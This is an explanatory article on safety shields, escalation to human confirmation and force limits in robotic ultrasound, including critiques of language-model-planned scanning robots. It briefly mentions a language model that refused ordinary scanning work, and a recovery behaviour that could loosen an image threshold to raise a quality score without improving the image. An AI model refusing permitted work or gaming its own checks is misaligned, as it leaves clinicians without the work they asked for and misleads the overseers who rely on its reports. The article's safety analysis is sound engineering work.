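# Safety shields and escalation to human confirmation in robotic ultrasound and other clinical robots

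## How a clinical robot is kept within limits

A clinical robot moves an instrument on or inside a patient's body, such as an ultrasound probe, a biopsy needle or a bone cutter. A surgeon steers every movement of most surgical robots on the American market. Some machines, many still in the laboratory, choose part of their own movement while they touch or operate on a patient. Their designers may add a safety shield, a runtime layer between the robot's controller and its motors that passes, alters or blocks each command according to stated limits. Designers may also write an escalation policy, which sets when the robot should retry, when it should replan and when it must wait for a person.

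Robotic ultrasound, in which a robotic arm holds and moves the probe, is a good first case because the robot has to press on the patient to do its job.

### Why the probe has to press

An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound into the body and builds a picture from the echoes. The sound barely crosses air, so a sonographer spreads gel on the skin and presses the probe against it. Pressing too lightly makes part of the picture drop out, and pressing too hard hurts the patient. Researchers measure this contact force in newtons (N). One newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams.

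According to *Robotic Ultrasound Imaging* (Jiang, Salcudean and Navab, 2023), the probe does not usually make complete contact with the skin at forces below about 1.2 N, and the acceptable maximum is about 20 N, depending on the tissue. Both figures come from earlier papers, and neither is a strict cutoff. *What Ranges of Probe Pressure Are Applied During Ultrasound Examinations?* (Suchoń, Burkacki and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies that measured probe force and reports typical values of 2.4 to 12 N. But one team in the review imaged the soft tissue of the arm and leg with less than 1 N, and another pressed with 30 N over the liver because the greater force gave the best reading of liver fat.

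The values below come from that review, except for the fetal scan measurements, which were taken on six women at a London hospital and come from *A Constant-Force End-Effector With Online Force Adjustment for Robotic Ultrasonography*.

| Examination | Contact force |
|---|---|
| Closing a small calf vein in healthy legs | about 1 N |
| Deep muscle of the abdominal wall | 0.9–5.3 N |
| Fetal anomaly scan | mean 4.7 N, 95th percentile 8.0 N |
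| Compressing deep leg veins to look for clots | 2–10 N |
| Carotid artery, gradual compression | 1–11 N |
| Liver fat measurement | 4 N and 30 N |

The force on an ultrasound probe affects the measurement as well as the patient's comfort. Pressing harder on a pregnant woman's abdomen raises the blood speed recorded in the fetal brain, which can make a healthy fetus appear anaemic. *The Need for Standardized Assessment of Muscle Quality* reports that the force a human operator applies can vary by up to 50% over 30 seconds.

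A designer therefore has to find several force values. Qin, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions*, distinguish the minimum force for a usable image, the ceiling that prevents injury, and the force at which a particular patient feels discomfort, which can be below the ceiling. Suchoń and colleagues conclude that the existing data do not define a universally safe threshold. *Medical Robotics for Ultrasound Imaging* (von Haxthausen, Böttger and colleagues, 2021) lists a 20 N limit for the MELODY system and a maximum force of 40 N for the ReMeDi system, although both are remote-controlled robots that scan hearts and abdomens.

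Von Haxthausen and colleagues point out that industrial standards for robots that work beside people give little help with clinical robots, because they typically aim to avoid direct contact. A patient lies under the moving tool on purpose, cannot get out of the way quickly and may be physically weak.

### One command, from plan to motor

Suppose a doctor asks for a scan of the carotid artery, which runs up the side of the neck. A planner turns the request into stages (place the probe, find the artery, sweep along it) and gives each stage a goal and some limits. Within each stage, a controller reads the image, the arm's position and the contact force many times a second, and each time proposes one small movement. The shield compares that proposal with the constraint set, meaning the commands and conditions it permits at that moment. These might be steps of up to 2 mm, a contact force between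 2 and 10 N, and a strip of neck that the probe may not leave. Whatever the shield lets through goes to the motors.

When a proposal falls outside the set, a natural rule is to choose the permitted command nearest to the proposed one:

ã = arg min ‖u − a‖, over all u in C(s)

Here a is the proposed command, s is the current state of the robot and patient, C(s) is the constraint set in that state, u is any command in that set, and ã is the command that reaches the motors. The double bars stand for distance. If a is already in the set, the nearest permitted command is a itself, so the shield changes nothing.

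Suppose a probe moves along a line in steps of at most 2 mm in either direction. If the controller proposes a step of 6 mm, the shield sends 2 mm instead, because that is the closest permitted step. Engineers call this clamping, and for a single proposed step a, in millimetres, they can write it as min(max(a, −2), 2).

When a command has two dimensions, the shape of the permitted set affects the direction in which the probe moves. Suppose the controller proposes 6 mm along the neck and 1 mm across it, a direction 9 degrees from the line of the neck. If the limit is 2 mm on each axis, the nearest permitted command is 2 mm along and 1 mm across, which changes the angle to 27 degrees. If the limit is 2 mm of total travel, the nearest permitted command is 1.97 mm along and 0.33 mm across, which keeps the original direction. When a command combines millimetres of travel with degrees of tilt, someone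 has to decide how many degrees count as one millimetre in order to define the nearest permitted command.

Sometimes no movement satisfies every limit at once, so the formula has no answer. The designer must supply a fallback for this case, normally a safe state such as holding still or withdrawing the probe.

Clamping each step to 2 mm limits the probe's speed to 20 mm per second at ten commands a second. It does not limit how far the probe can travel. If the controller keeps commanding the same spot 6 mm away, the probe gets there in three clamped steps. The region limit is what keeps the probe out of a given area. The step limit does not cap the force either, because the force a 2 mm step produces depends on how stiff the tissue is.

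### Proved shields and hand-written limits

The idea of a shield comes from circuit design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small component to hardware too complex to verify in full. The component enforces a few critical properties while the hardware runs. Their example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

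A shield that held every light at red would satisfy all of this, so Bloem and colleagues add a requirement of minimum interference, under which the shield changes the output only when it has to, and as little as possible. They measure the change as a distance between the controller's outputs and the shield's. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) similarly specifies a hard requirement that the shield must always meet and a count of altered signals that it should keep low. Choosing the nearest permitted command applies the same idea to a robot's position and force. Unlike a shield on a running circuit, a robot arm's shield can also halt the system it controls.

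*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended shielding to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the learner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The replacement can be any fixed safe action, so only some shields are designed to pick the nearest one.

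Their method accounts for what could happen next, which a simple clamp cannot do. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is within the limit, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would raise it to 100, and the specification requires it to stay below 100.

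The method finds such limits by treating the environment as an opponent that may do anything the model allows. It permits an action only if the shield could still keep the tank safe against every later move. This proves that the tank stays safe, but the proof holds only if the model is accurate. If 3 litres a second come through the pipe, the tank can go from 93 to 102 even though the shield works as designed. For an ultrasound probe, the model would need bounds on the stiffness of the tissue, on how fast a patient can cough or turn towards the probe, and on the delay in the force reading. These bounds are harder to justify than a bound on the flow through a pipe.

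Newer work loosens the scheme. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) concerns guarantees in terms of probability, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns shields that rest on a learned model. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each next state for each action.)

A hand-written list of limits comes with no such guarantee. Jiang and colleagues describe an ultrasound robot with a force sensor on either side of the probe face. The probe moves down 3.1 mm when the force is below 1 N and up 3.1 mm when it is above 8 N, and the robot scans only while both sensors read between 1 and 8 N. An engineer can read and change this rule within minutes. But the rule doesn't ensure that the force stays under 8 N, since on a stiff surface a single 3.1 mm step down from 0.9 N might overshoot.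 Jiang and colleagues add that the rule needs improvement to handle differences between patients.

Testing provides the evidence for a list of limits, while a proved shield is supported by a proof and by testing of the model the proof relies on. If a manufacturer advertises a "safety shield" without saying which kind it is, a hospital learns very little about the evidence behind it.

### The escalation ladder

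A shield checks commands one at a time. It can clamp a hundred of them in a row while the image stays black, and every one of those hundred commands will have been within limits. Something else has to notice that the task is failing. A typical ladder, of the sort that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedUS-FS*, built for an ultrasound robot, runs as follows:

1. Local recovery: the robot makes a small correction within the current step. It backs off, searches nearby or restores contact.
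2. Replanning: after local recovery has failed, the planner changes the sequence or goals of the task, for example by approaching the artery from lower on the neck.
3. Human confirmation: the robot pauses, shows a person what went wrong and what it could do next, and continues only with approval.
4. Stop: the robot gives up the task and enters its safe state.

Escalation means passing a problem up this ladder, by default one rung at a time, though some events should skip rungs. The robot can reasonably retry a few times locally after losing the image, but it should not do so after a sudden jump in contact force, because each retry pushes on the patient again.

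The designer has to set how many times the robot can retry, which readings make it ask a person immediately, and which make it stop immediately. The shield's log is useful for this, because a long run of clamped commands suggests that the controller is repeatedly pushing against its limits and that continuing won't help.

The final fallback also needs careful choice. Holding still is not always safe, because a belly that rises with each breath pushes against a rigidly locked arm and increases the force. Withdrawing the probe avoids this but requires another movement from a robot that has just had a problem. The choice is different for a needle that is already inside an organ.

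### Confirmation, supervision and sign-off

Product descriptions often say that a clinician stays "in the loop", a phrase covering arrangements that protect the patient in quite different ways. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the clinician does nothing.

| Arrangement | When it applies | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | Before the robot starts or continues an action | The robot does not proceed |
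| Supervision | While the robot acts | The robot carries on |
| Clinical sign-off | After the robot has finished | The result waits, but the scan has already happened |

Supervision means that a person watches, or is nearby, and can stop the robot whether or not it has requested input. This depends on the person's attention and reaction time. If the probe moves at 20 mm per second and the supervisor needs one second to reach the button, the probe travels another 20 mm in that time. Clinical sign-off, a clinician's approval of the images or result, happens after the scan, so it can catch poor images but can't prevent an injury such as a bruise. Of the three, only human confirmation blocks the action until a person approves it, and its value depends on the information that person has when approving.

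Real systems combine confirmation with supervision. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes the TSolution One, a robot that mills bone automatically in knee and hip surgery. Its software designs a plan for the individual patient, and the surgeon supervises the milling by watching a monitor and the cutting tool. According to the paper, robots of this type reduce risk by requiring the surgeon to review the automated actions and decide which to execute. The surgeon confirms the plan, then supervises the cutting without confirming each cut.

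*The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery and training, recommends stating the handover plan, override rights and accountable supervisor for each automated function. A hospital would learn much more from these details than from a statement that a human is "in the loop".

### Levels of autonomy

Lee and colleagues use a scale of five levels of autonomy. At Level 1, the surgeon controls the robot continuously. A Level 2 robot can execute preprogrammed actions for a specific task, and a Level 3 robot can also generate a strategy for the individual patient. Level 4 is high autonomy, which *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes as performing whole procedures with minimal human intervention, and Level 5 involves no human. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023, of which 42 were at Level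 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3.

An autonomy level means little unless the scale is named, and even similar scales can rate the same kind of task differently. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling TSolution One at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts autonomous bone milling under supervision at level 4, on a similar scale that runs up to level 5. For ultrasound robots, von Haxthausen and colleagues use a nine-level scale on which level 4 is decision support and level 9 is full autonomy.

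A level does not measure danger either. Lee and colleagues say that risk depends on the procedure, and their Level 3 group includes both a robot that extracts hair follicles and the one that mills bone.

Qin and colleagues usefully ask who makes each decision in the workflow: where to place the probe, how hard to press, whether the image is good enough, when the scan is complete, and how to recover from a failure. They also separate engineering autonomy, such as stable contact and accurate path tracking, from diagnostic autonomy, which a robot can largely lack even when its engineering autonomy is high. Diagnostic autonomy requires validated judgements about image quality and agreement with clinical diagnosis.

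### What a clean record can show

Studies of these systems are small, and many report that nothing bad happened. The rule of three gives a quick idea of how much such a result is worth. If an event has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still turn up one time in twenty:

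(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

If no events occur in 25 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/25, or 12% (the exact figure is 11.3%). A robot that harmed one patient in nine would still get through 25 patients without harming any of them about one time in twenty. To support a claim of fewer than one event per 1,000 scans, a manufacturer would need around 3,000 scans with no events.

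In one study that Suchoń and colleagues include, none of 30 women reported discomfort from a perineal probe that pressed with up to 10 N. The true rate of discomfort could still be as high as about one in ten. In another study, four volunteers reported no pain from a robotic spine scan. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few people, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53%. Suchoń and colleagues suggest from the lack of reported harm that patients tolerate these forces, but many of the studies they included did not discuss patient comfort at all, which is weaker evidence than a report that no patient had discomfort.

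The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the intended use. Twenty-five sweeps over one healthy volunteer do not meet this assumption because they share a body and a calibration, so the sample size for predicting what will happen with the next patient is closer to one. Trials on twenty-five patients of different builds might meet it.

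## An ultrasound robot with a planner, a shield and an escalation policy

EmbodiedUS-FS is a design for an ultrasound robot that works from a doctor's spoken instructions, using a planner, a controller, a safety shield and an escalation policy. Zhang and colleagues released it as a preprint in June 2026. The planner, called the "Slow Brain", uses LLaMA3, a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text), to turn the instruction into stages. The controller, called the "Fast Brain", moves the probe within each stage.

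Part of the planner comes from an earlier robot that Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) described in *Transforming Surgical Interventions with Embodied Intelligence for Ultrasound Robotics*. That robot repeated a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting until it finished the scan or exceeded an error threshold. Xu and colleagues don't describe a shield or explain what the robot does after it exceeds the threshold. Zhang and colleagues use the same models of arm and scanner and add a shield and rules for responding to failures.

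### From an instruction to a checked plan

Suppose a doctor says, "Scan the carotid artery and give priority to image quality." Software converts the speech to text, and the Slow Brain produces a plan for each stage of the scan:

P_k = S_slow(D, z_t, K)

Here D is the instruction text, z_t is a summary of the scan so far (including completed stages and past failures), K is a knowledge base, and P_k is the plan for stage k. Each plan contains a goal, a list of permitted operations, limits on their settings, conditions for ending the stage, and a strategy for recovering from failure.

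The Slow Brain first sorts the instruction into fields such as body part, target and the doctor's preferences, and marks anything uncertain or missing. The instruction above omits which side of the neck to scan. Zhang and colleagues leave such gaps to the later retrieval and checking steps. That may work for a missing scan speed, but the robot can't look up in a handbook which side the doctor meant.

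Next, the Slow Brain searches the knowledge base. One half lists the robot's APIs (application programming interfaces), named functions that software can call, for example to start the camera or outline the artery in an image. The other half is a handbook that gives the order of the steps. Language models need both kinds of information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model without it invented a function called "depthCamera" instead of using the real one, "Run_camera". Another reply was a refusal to scan, on the grounds that a language model cannot perform physical examinations.

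The search uses an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers so that software can find the entries closest in meaning to the instruction. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the correct handbook entry came first for 88% of queries and the correct API for 86%. Zhang and colleagues adapt the same embedding model but do not report these figures for their own version.

The Slow Brain then produces a task graph, in which each node is a stage and each arrow shows which stage may come next, including after a failure. USPilot, another ultrasound robot that plans with a language model, also uses a graph to organise its API calls (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2025). In the handbook of Xu and colleagues, a carotid scan consists of starting the depth camera, displaying a model of the artery, activating the robot, outlining the artery in the image, and printing a report.

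Finally, a rule-based verifier checks that each API in the plan exists and is on the permitted list, that the settings are valid, that the order follows the handbook, that the conditions for starting the stage hold, and that the plan defines both success and failure exits. If a check fails, the system tries a small repair, such as replacing an API, and replans if that does not work.

### The shield and its three kinds of limit

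During the scan, the Fast Brain combines the ultrasound image, the arm's position, the contact force and any estimate of the patient's movement into a state, s_t. From this it proposes an action, a_t, such as a small shift of the probe. Zhang and colleagues write that the rule for choosing actions can be hand-written, learned or a mixture, but they do not say which they built.

The shield checks the proposal before it reaches the motors:

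(ã_t, e_t) = Ω_safe(a_t, s_t, P_k)

The first output, ã_t, is the action after the shield has passed, clamped or blocked it. The second, e_t, is an escalation flag. If it is zero, the robot executes ã_t. Otherwise, it indicates whether the Slow Brain should replan or a person should step in.

The shield's constraint set has three parts.

| Constraint class | What it limits | Source of the limits |
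|---|---|---|
| Motion | Changes in probe pose, velocity, acceleration, step size | Stage plan and the arm's hardware limits |
| Force | Contact force f_t, kept between f_min(k) and f_max(k) | Stage objective and handbook |
| Task and region | APIs, their settings, the area the probe may search | Stage plan |

The force limit is harder to enforce than the other two. The shield can measure the size of a step exactly and reduce it, but the force the step produces also depends on the tissue and the patient. To keep the force below f_max(k), the shield must either predict the force a movement will cause or react to the latest reading, by which time the force may already be too high. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how to predict the force.

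The lower force limit, f_min(k), keeps the probe in contact with the skin. When the robot withdraws its probe in an emergency, the force drops to zero, which is below any f_min(k) greater than zero. The shield will treat this as a violation unless it has an exception for withdrawal, which the preprint does not mention.

### When the artery disappears

Suppose the patient swallows during the sweep and the artery slides out of the image. The Fast Brain calculates an image-quality score, q_t, from measures such as how clearly the target shows and how stable its outline is. When the score falls below the stage's threshold, τ_k, or keeps getting worse, the Fast Brain starts local recovery. It chooses among five behaviours:

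- It moves the probe back a little along the last stable direction and adjusts the angle.
- It searches a small area around the probe.
- It changes the contact force or the probe angle to restore contact.
- It changes the settings of the image-processing software and tries again.
- It returns to the last workable point in the current stage and repeats the work from there.

The fourth behaviour doesn't move the probe, so it cannot hurt the patient directly, but it could hide a poor image. Xu and colleagues' image-processing function has an adjustable threshold for outlining the artery. If a similar setting affects the quality score, a more permissive threshold could raise the score without improving the image. The robot would then continue the sweep while outlining the wrong tissue. A designer could prevent this by calculating the score with settings that the recovery behaviour cannot change.

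If the score is still too low after M attempts, the Fast Brain passes the problem to the Slow Brain, along with the type of failure and the recent quality scores and actions. It does so earlier if the image is poor during a high-risk state. Zhang and colleagues do not give the value of M, although it affects the patient as well as the efficiency of the scan.

Two functions decide what happens next. One triggers replanning:

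r_t = Γ_replan(s_t, q_t, H, P_k)

H is the recent history of actions, quality scores, recovery attempts and conflicts with the shield. When r_t equals 1, the Slow Brain keeps the completed stages and changes the rest of the plan. The other function triggers human confirmation:

h_t = Γ_human(s_t, q_t, δ_k, ξ_t)

Here δ_k is the verifier's result for the plan, and ξ_t summarises the risks, including how many times in a row the robot has failed and how often its actions have conflicted with the limits. When h_t equals 1, the robot pauses and asks medical staff to confirm the next action or take over.

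Zhang and colleagues give no formula for either function, so the conditions they list are the main guide to how the functions behave. Persistent failure to recover triggers replanning. Unsafe actions, unresolved conflicts in the plan, sustained poor images and loss of the target trigger human confirmation. These conditions overlap, since an artery that stays lost after M attempts meets a condition for each response. According to the preprint, replanning takes priority when a change of strategy could solve the problem, but Zhang and colleagues give no rule for judging when it could.

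The choice determines how long the robot keeps trying before it alerts a person. With M = 3 and two replans allowed, the robot could make nine recovery attempts first. The preprint sets no maximum number of replans. Consecutive failures should eventually trigger human confirmation, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how many it takes.

When the robot asks for help, staff receive a summary of the current stage, the system's own diagnosis of the failure, the recent actions, the trend in image quality and some suggested options. They can read it quickly, but it omits the contact force, which a clinician would want to know before agreeing to another attempt. If the probe has lost contact but the summary gives patient movement as the cause, the clinician starts from the wrong explanation, and people also make mistakes when they confirm a machine's suggestions. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether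 the paused probe stays pressed against the neck.

Neither trigger covers reports of pain from the patient, who may feel discomfort even when the force is within the limits. A designer could add a trigger for this, for example a handheld button that lets the patient pause the robot and call staff.

### Plans that pass the check and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation study to measure what each part of the planner contributes. They started with the language model alone and added one component at a time. All figures are percentages.

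| Planner | Intent accuracy | API accuracy | Correct task graph | Valid plan | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 78 | 42 | 25 | 30 | 22 |
| + API search | 80 | 62 | 38 | 52 | 40 |
| + handbook search | 82 | 74 | 55 | 70 | 58 |
| + task graph | 83 | 77 | 66 | 76 | 65 |
| + verifier | 84 | 79 | 68 | 92 | 74 |

The two searches account for most of the improvement, raising overall success from 22% to 58%. This fits earlier results from Xu and colleagues, who ran each setup 20 times. Their robot never completed the full sequence of API calls with the API search alone, but it did so in 80% of runs when the handbook was added.

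The verifier produced the largest single rise in success after the searches, from 65% to 74%, and raised the share of valid plans from 76% to 92%. But Zhang and colleagues measure validity with the same verifier that the planner uses to find and repair its mistakes, so the planner will naturally score well on it. The verifier improved the other three measures by only one or two percentage points.

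A plan counts as successful only if it is valid and also meets standards for intent, APIs and task graph. When Zhang and colleagues added the verifier, the share of valid plans rose from 76% to 92%, but the share of successful plans rose only from 65% to 74%. Plans that were valid but unsuccessful therefore increased from 11% to 18% of cases, and made up about one in five of the final planner's valid plans.

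These failures matter more for safety than the rejected plans do, because the system can catch an invalid plan before the robot moves, whereas a valid plan goes to the Fast Brain. If the doctor asks for the left carotid and the robot plans a scan of the right, the plan may still use existing APIs, settings within range and steps in the correct order, so no rule about its format will detect the error. Someone has to compare the plan with what the doctor wanted, for example by showing the doctor the chosen side and target before the scan starts. EmbodiedUS-FS asks for human confirmation when it detects a conflict, but a plan of this kind doesn't produce one.

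The 18% may be too low. In three of the five rows, more plans are scored as successful than as having a correct task graph. In the last row, the figures are 74% and 68%. If success requires a correct graph, either the success score uses a looser standard for the graph than the separate graph score does, or one of the figures is wrong. Under the stricter standard, at most 68% of the plans in the last row could succeed, and at least 24% would be valid but unsuccessful.

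The data are another weakness. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 handbook samples and 1,000 API samples, and used the same dataset to train the embedding model that performs the searches. They do not say how many test instructions they used or whether they kept those instructions out of the training. The earlier robot had a similar dataset, and a reviewer warned that the system might do well on its own data and worse on anything new. Xu and colleagues replied that medical professionals and robotics experts supplied the knowledge base and that GPT-4, another language model, helped generate the training data. Doctors interrupt themselves, use local abbreviations and change their minds, so a planner's score on generated instructions may not predict its performance in a clinic.

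### Limits that depend on the plan

The stage plan also sets some of the shield's limits. This helps because a fixed maximum force low enough for every examination would make some examinations impossible. But a planning error can then change the limits that are supposed to protect the patient from errors.

Suppose the doctor asks for a carotid scan and the search returns the handbook entry for measuring liver fat. If the plan then sets f_max(k) to the 30 N used in one liver study, the Fast Brain could press on the neck with 25 N, more than twice the highest carotid value of 11 N, and the shield would not block it.

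The verifier might not catch a retrieval mistake, because it compares the plan with the API and handbook entries that the search returned. If the search returned the wrong entry, the plan would still match it. One retrieval mistake can affect the planner, the verifier and the shield together, so a designer can't estimate the chance of all three failing by multiplying their separate failure rates.

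The mistake might not appear in the safety results either. Zhang and colleagues count excessive force as a violation but don't say whether "excessive" means outside the current plan's range or above a fixed medical limit. If they use the plan's range and the plan allows up to 30 N on the neck, pressing there with 25 N doesn't count as a violation.

A safer design would give the shield a second force limit that the planner cannot change:

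f_max = min(f_max(k), F_region)

F_region is a fixed maximum for the part of the body under the probe. The plan can set a lower limit but not a higher one. Zhang and colleagues do something similar for motion, applying the arm's hardware limits alongside the plan's. But those hardware limits reflect what the arm can do, which may be much more than is safe for a patient.

The value of F_region must also come from a source that does not share the planner's mistakes. If the shield relies on the Slow Brain for the region, and the Slow Brain outputs "abdomen" when the probe is on the neck, the shield will apply the abdominal maximum to the neck. A clinician could select the region on a screen, or separate software could identify it from the depth camera. Both options add a step that can fail, but the protection would be lost only if that failure coincided with a planning error.

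### What the shield and escalation changed

Zhang and colleagues then tested the robot while the patient or target moved, contact varied, or the target drifted out of view. They compared versions of the system with different layers. They reported completion, recovery and finding a lost target again as percentages.

| System | Completed | Recovered | Found lost target | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
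| Single language-model chain | 22 | 26 | 24 | not reported |
| Slow Brain only | 37 | 40 | 36 | not reported |
| Slow Brain and Fast Brain | 64 | 71 | 69 | 8.5 |
| With shield | 66 | 72 | 70 | 2.1 |
| Full system with escalation | 74 | 79 | 77 | 1.6 |

The Fast Brain raised the completion rate the most, from 37% to 64%. The shield had little effect on completion but cut violations by about three quarters. Escalation raised completion by another eight percentage points. The full system still failed to find the artery or other target again in 23% of the episodes in which it lost it.

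The preprint doesn't give the number of episodes, which makes the fall in violations hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues say they report either the total number of violations or the number per 100 episodes. A single total cannot be 8.5, so a rate per 100 episodes is more likely. Four violations in 47 episodes would give 8.5, and one in 47 would give 2.1. The completion rates also fit, since 30 and 31 completed episodes out of 47 round to 64% and 66%. Five violations in total would be weak evidence, because even if the shield had no effect, at least four of the five would fall in the group without it about 20% of the time.

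The experiment may also have been much larger. A fourth configuration, which used replanning but was not the full system, had 2.0 violations per 100 episodes. If Zhang and colleagues ran all four configurations for the same number of episodes and did not average over repeated runs, they must have run at least 562 episodes of each to get rates of 8.5, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.6. With 562 episodes each, the shield would have reduced violations from 48 to 12, which chance could hardly explain. The further drop from 2.1 to 1.6 would be from 12 violations to nine. If escalation had no effect on safety, a drop at least that large would still occur about one time in three.

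It is also unclear why violations remain with the shield in place. Zhang and colleagues count excessive force, oversized movements, actions outside the permitted bounds and illegal operations. A working shield should reduce the last three to zero, because it can check for them before the robot moves. The remaining violations may therefore all involve force, which the shield cannot control directly. If some were oversized movements, the shield would be faulty. A breakdown by type would settle this and show how far and for how long the force exceeded the limit. At present, an excess of 0.2 N for a tenth of a second counts as one violation, the same as an excess of 10 N for three seconds.

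The rise in completion from 66% to 74% is also ambiguous, but for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues credit both replanning and human confirmation, but they don't say whether an episode counts as completed if a person intervened, or how often the robot asked for help. Reaching 74% would be considerably more impressive if the robot rarely asked, since a robot that asked in every episode could complete nearly all of them. The configuration with 2.0 violations completed 71% of its episodes. If human confirmation was the part it lacked, replanning accounts for five of the eight percentage points and human help for the other three.

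The replanning results also suggest that some failures may have gone unnoticed. The full system completed 74% of the episodes in which it replanned, the same share as across all episodes. If both figures come from the same runs, the robot also failed in about 26% of the episodes in which it never replanned. Some of these failures may have gone directly to a person or ended in a safety stop, but in others neither trigger may have fired. The preprint does not separate failures that led to a call for help, which are acceptable in a clinic, from those the robot didn't recognise, which are much more worrying.

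Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the probe pressed on a phantom, a person or a simulated body in these tests. They conclude that the results validate gains in both task success and safety, and they leave larger-scale work in real clinical settings for later. The results suggest that fast local correction is useful and that a shield can reduce violations of its own limits, but they cannot be used to estimate the risk to a patient.

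### An agent that follows scanning guidelines

Three months earlier, *From Scanning Guidelines to Action* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) described a robot that relies more directly on the language model. The model looks up the guideline for the requested scan, chooses a software tool, reads the result, and chooses the next tool. The tools plan a path over the body, move the arm, adjust contact with the skin, speak to the patient, and refine the path after the first sweep.

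If the image is poor, the model can repeat a step, change the path or adjust the force. This resembles local recovery and replanning in EmbodiedUS-FS, but the same model handles both. Bi and colleagues don't describe a maximum number of attempts, a separate shield or a step at which the robot must ask a person.

They put much of their effort into training the model to choose the right tool. A larger language model wrote reference answers, and a smaller one earned a reward for matching them. Choosing the wrong tool cost 0.5 points. Choosing the right one earned between 0.1 and 1 point:

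reward = 0.1 + 0.9 × s

The score s ranges from 0 to 1. Half of it depends on whether the model supplied the expected settings, and half on whether their values were correct. Suppose a command needs a path and a speed, weighted equally, and the model gives the right path but the wrong speed. It gets full marks for including both settings and half marks for their values, so s = 0.75 and the reward is 0.775. The reward is the same whether the speed is slightly outside the accepted range or ten times too high, so a separate speed limit would be very important for a model trained this way.

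Bi and colleagues tested the trained model on ten guidelines that were not in its training data, without scanning a patient. The share of steps with the correct tool and settings rose from 65% to 90%, and the share of successful scanning tasks from 54% to 92%. The reported task rates, 0.5384 and 0.9230, match 7 and 12 successes out of 13. If there were only 13 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the final success rate is 64% to almost 100%.

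The trained model's success rate was higher for whole tasks than for individual steps. This is surprising because a model that got each of six independent steps right 90% of the time would complete only about half its tasks without a mistake. Either the model often recovered from wrong steps, or many of the "wrong" steps were reasonable choices that differed from the larger model's answer. If the second explanation is right, step accuracy measures agreement between two language models more than it measures correct scanning.

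The robot then scanned the gallbladder, spine and kidney in three volunteers. A scan counted as successful if the target organ appeared correctly in the image. All the spine and kidney scans succeeded, and one gallbladder scan failed. The gallbladder lies partly under the ribs, so the patient often has to take a deep breath and hold it while the probe moves into position. Bi and colleagues attribute the failure to the close coordination this requires between patient and robot. They do not say how many times the robot tried before the scan ended, or who decided to end it.

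## Force limits tested on phantoms

A shield can keep every command within its limits while the force on the patient keeps rising, because the patient moves too. The simplest model treats the tissue as a spring:

F = k × d

Here F is the contact force, d is how far the probe has pressed into the surface, and k is the stiffness of the tissue in newtons per millimetre. The robot's commands change only the probe's position. If the belly rises by 5 mm under a stationary probe, d increases by 5 mm, as if the probe had moved down. But the controller has not commanded any movement, so there is no command for the shield to clamp.

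### How far the force overshoots

Suppose the surface moves towards the probe at speed v, and the robot retreats when the force passes a limit, F_L. Before the arm starts to move back there is a delay, τ, while the robot reads the sensor, calculates a response and gets the arm moving. The surface advances by v × τ in that time, so the force reaches:

F_peak = F_L + k v τ

If the arm then retreats at a speed u that is greater than v, the force falls back to the limit. The total time above the limit is:

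T = τ + vτ / (u − v) = uτ / (u − v)

*Contact-Adaptive Robotic Ultrasound Probe Control for Tissue Exploration and Continuous Task-Relevant Visualization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a stiffness of 0.374 N/mm for the padded abdomen of a mannequin. If a surface this stiff rises at 20 mm per second and the robot responds after 0.2 seconds, the surface advances 4 mm and adds 1.5 N, so a robot with a 5 N limit presses with 6.5 N. If the robot then retreats at 30 mm per second, the force stays above the limit for 0.6 seconds, including the delay. A faster retreat would shorten this time without lowering the peak, and a retreat slower than 20 mm per second would not bring the force down until the patient stopped moving.

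Other phantoms are much stiffer. In *Dual-Rate Force-Image Control with Model-Based Orientation Limits for Robotic Ultrasound*, Foster, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a median stiffness of 1.13 N/mm on gelatin. In *Contact-Aware Impedance Controller for Robot-Assisted Ultrasound Imaging*, Arefin and Tiryaki (2026) needed about 15 N to press 3 mm into agar, an average of 5 N/mm. The table uses the same speed and delay for all three surfaces.

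| Surface | Stiffness | Force added by a 2 mm step | Overshoot in the example | Peak with a 5 N limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded mannequin | 0.374 N/mm | 0.7 N | 1.5 N | 6.5 N |
| Gelatin | 1.13 N/mm | 2.3 N | 4.5 N | 9.5 N |
| Agar | 5 N/mm | 10 N | 20 N | 25 N |

The force stays above the limit for 0.6 seconds on every surface, because T does not depend on k. A short recovery time is therefore not evidence that the peak force was low.

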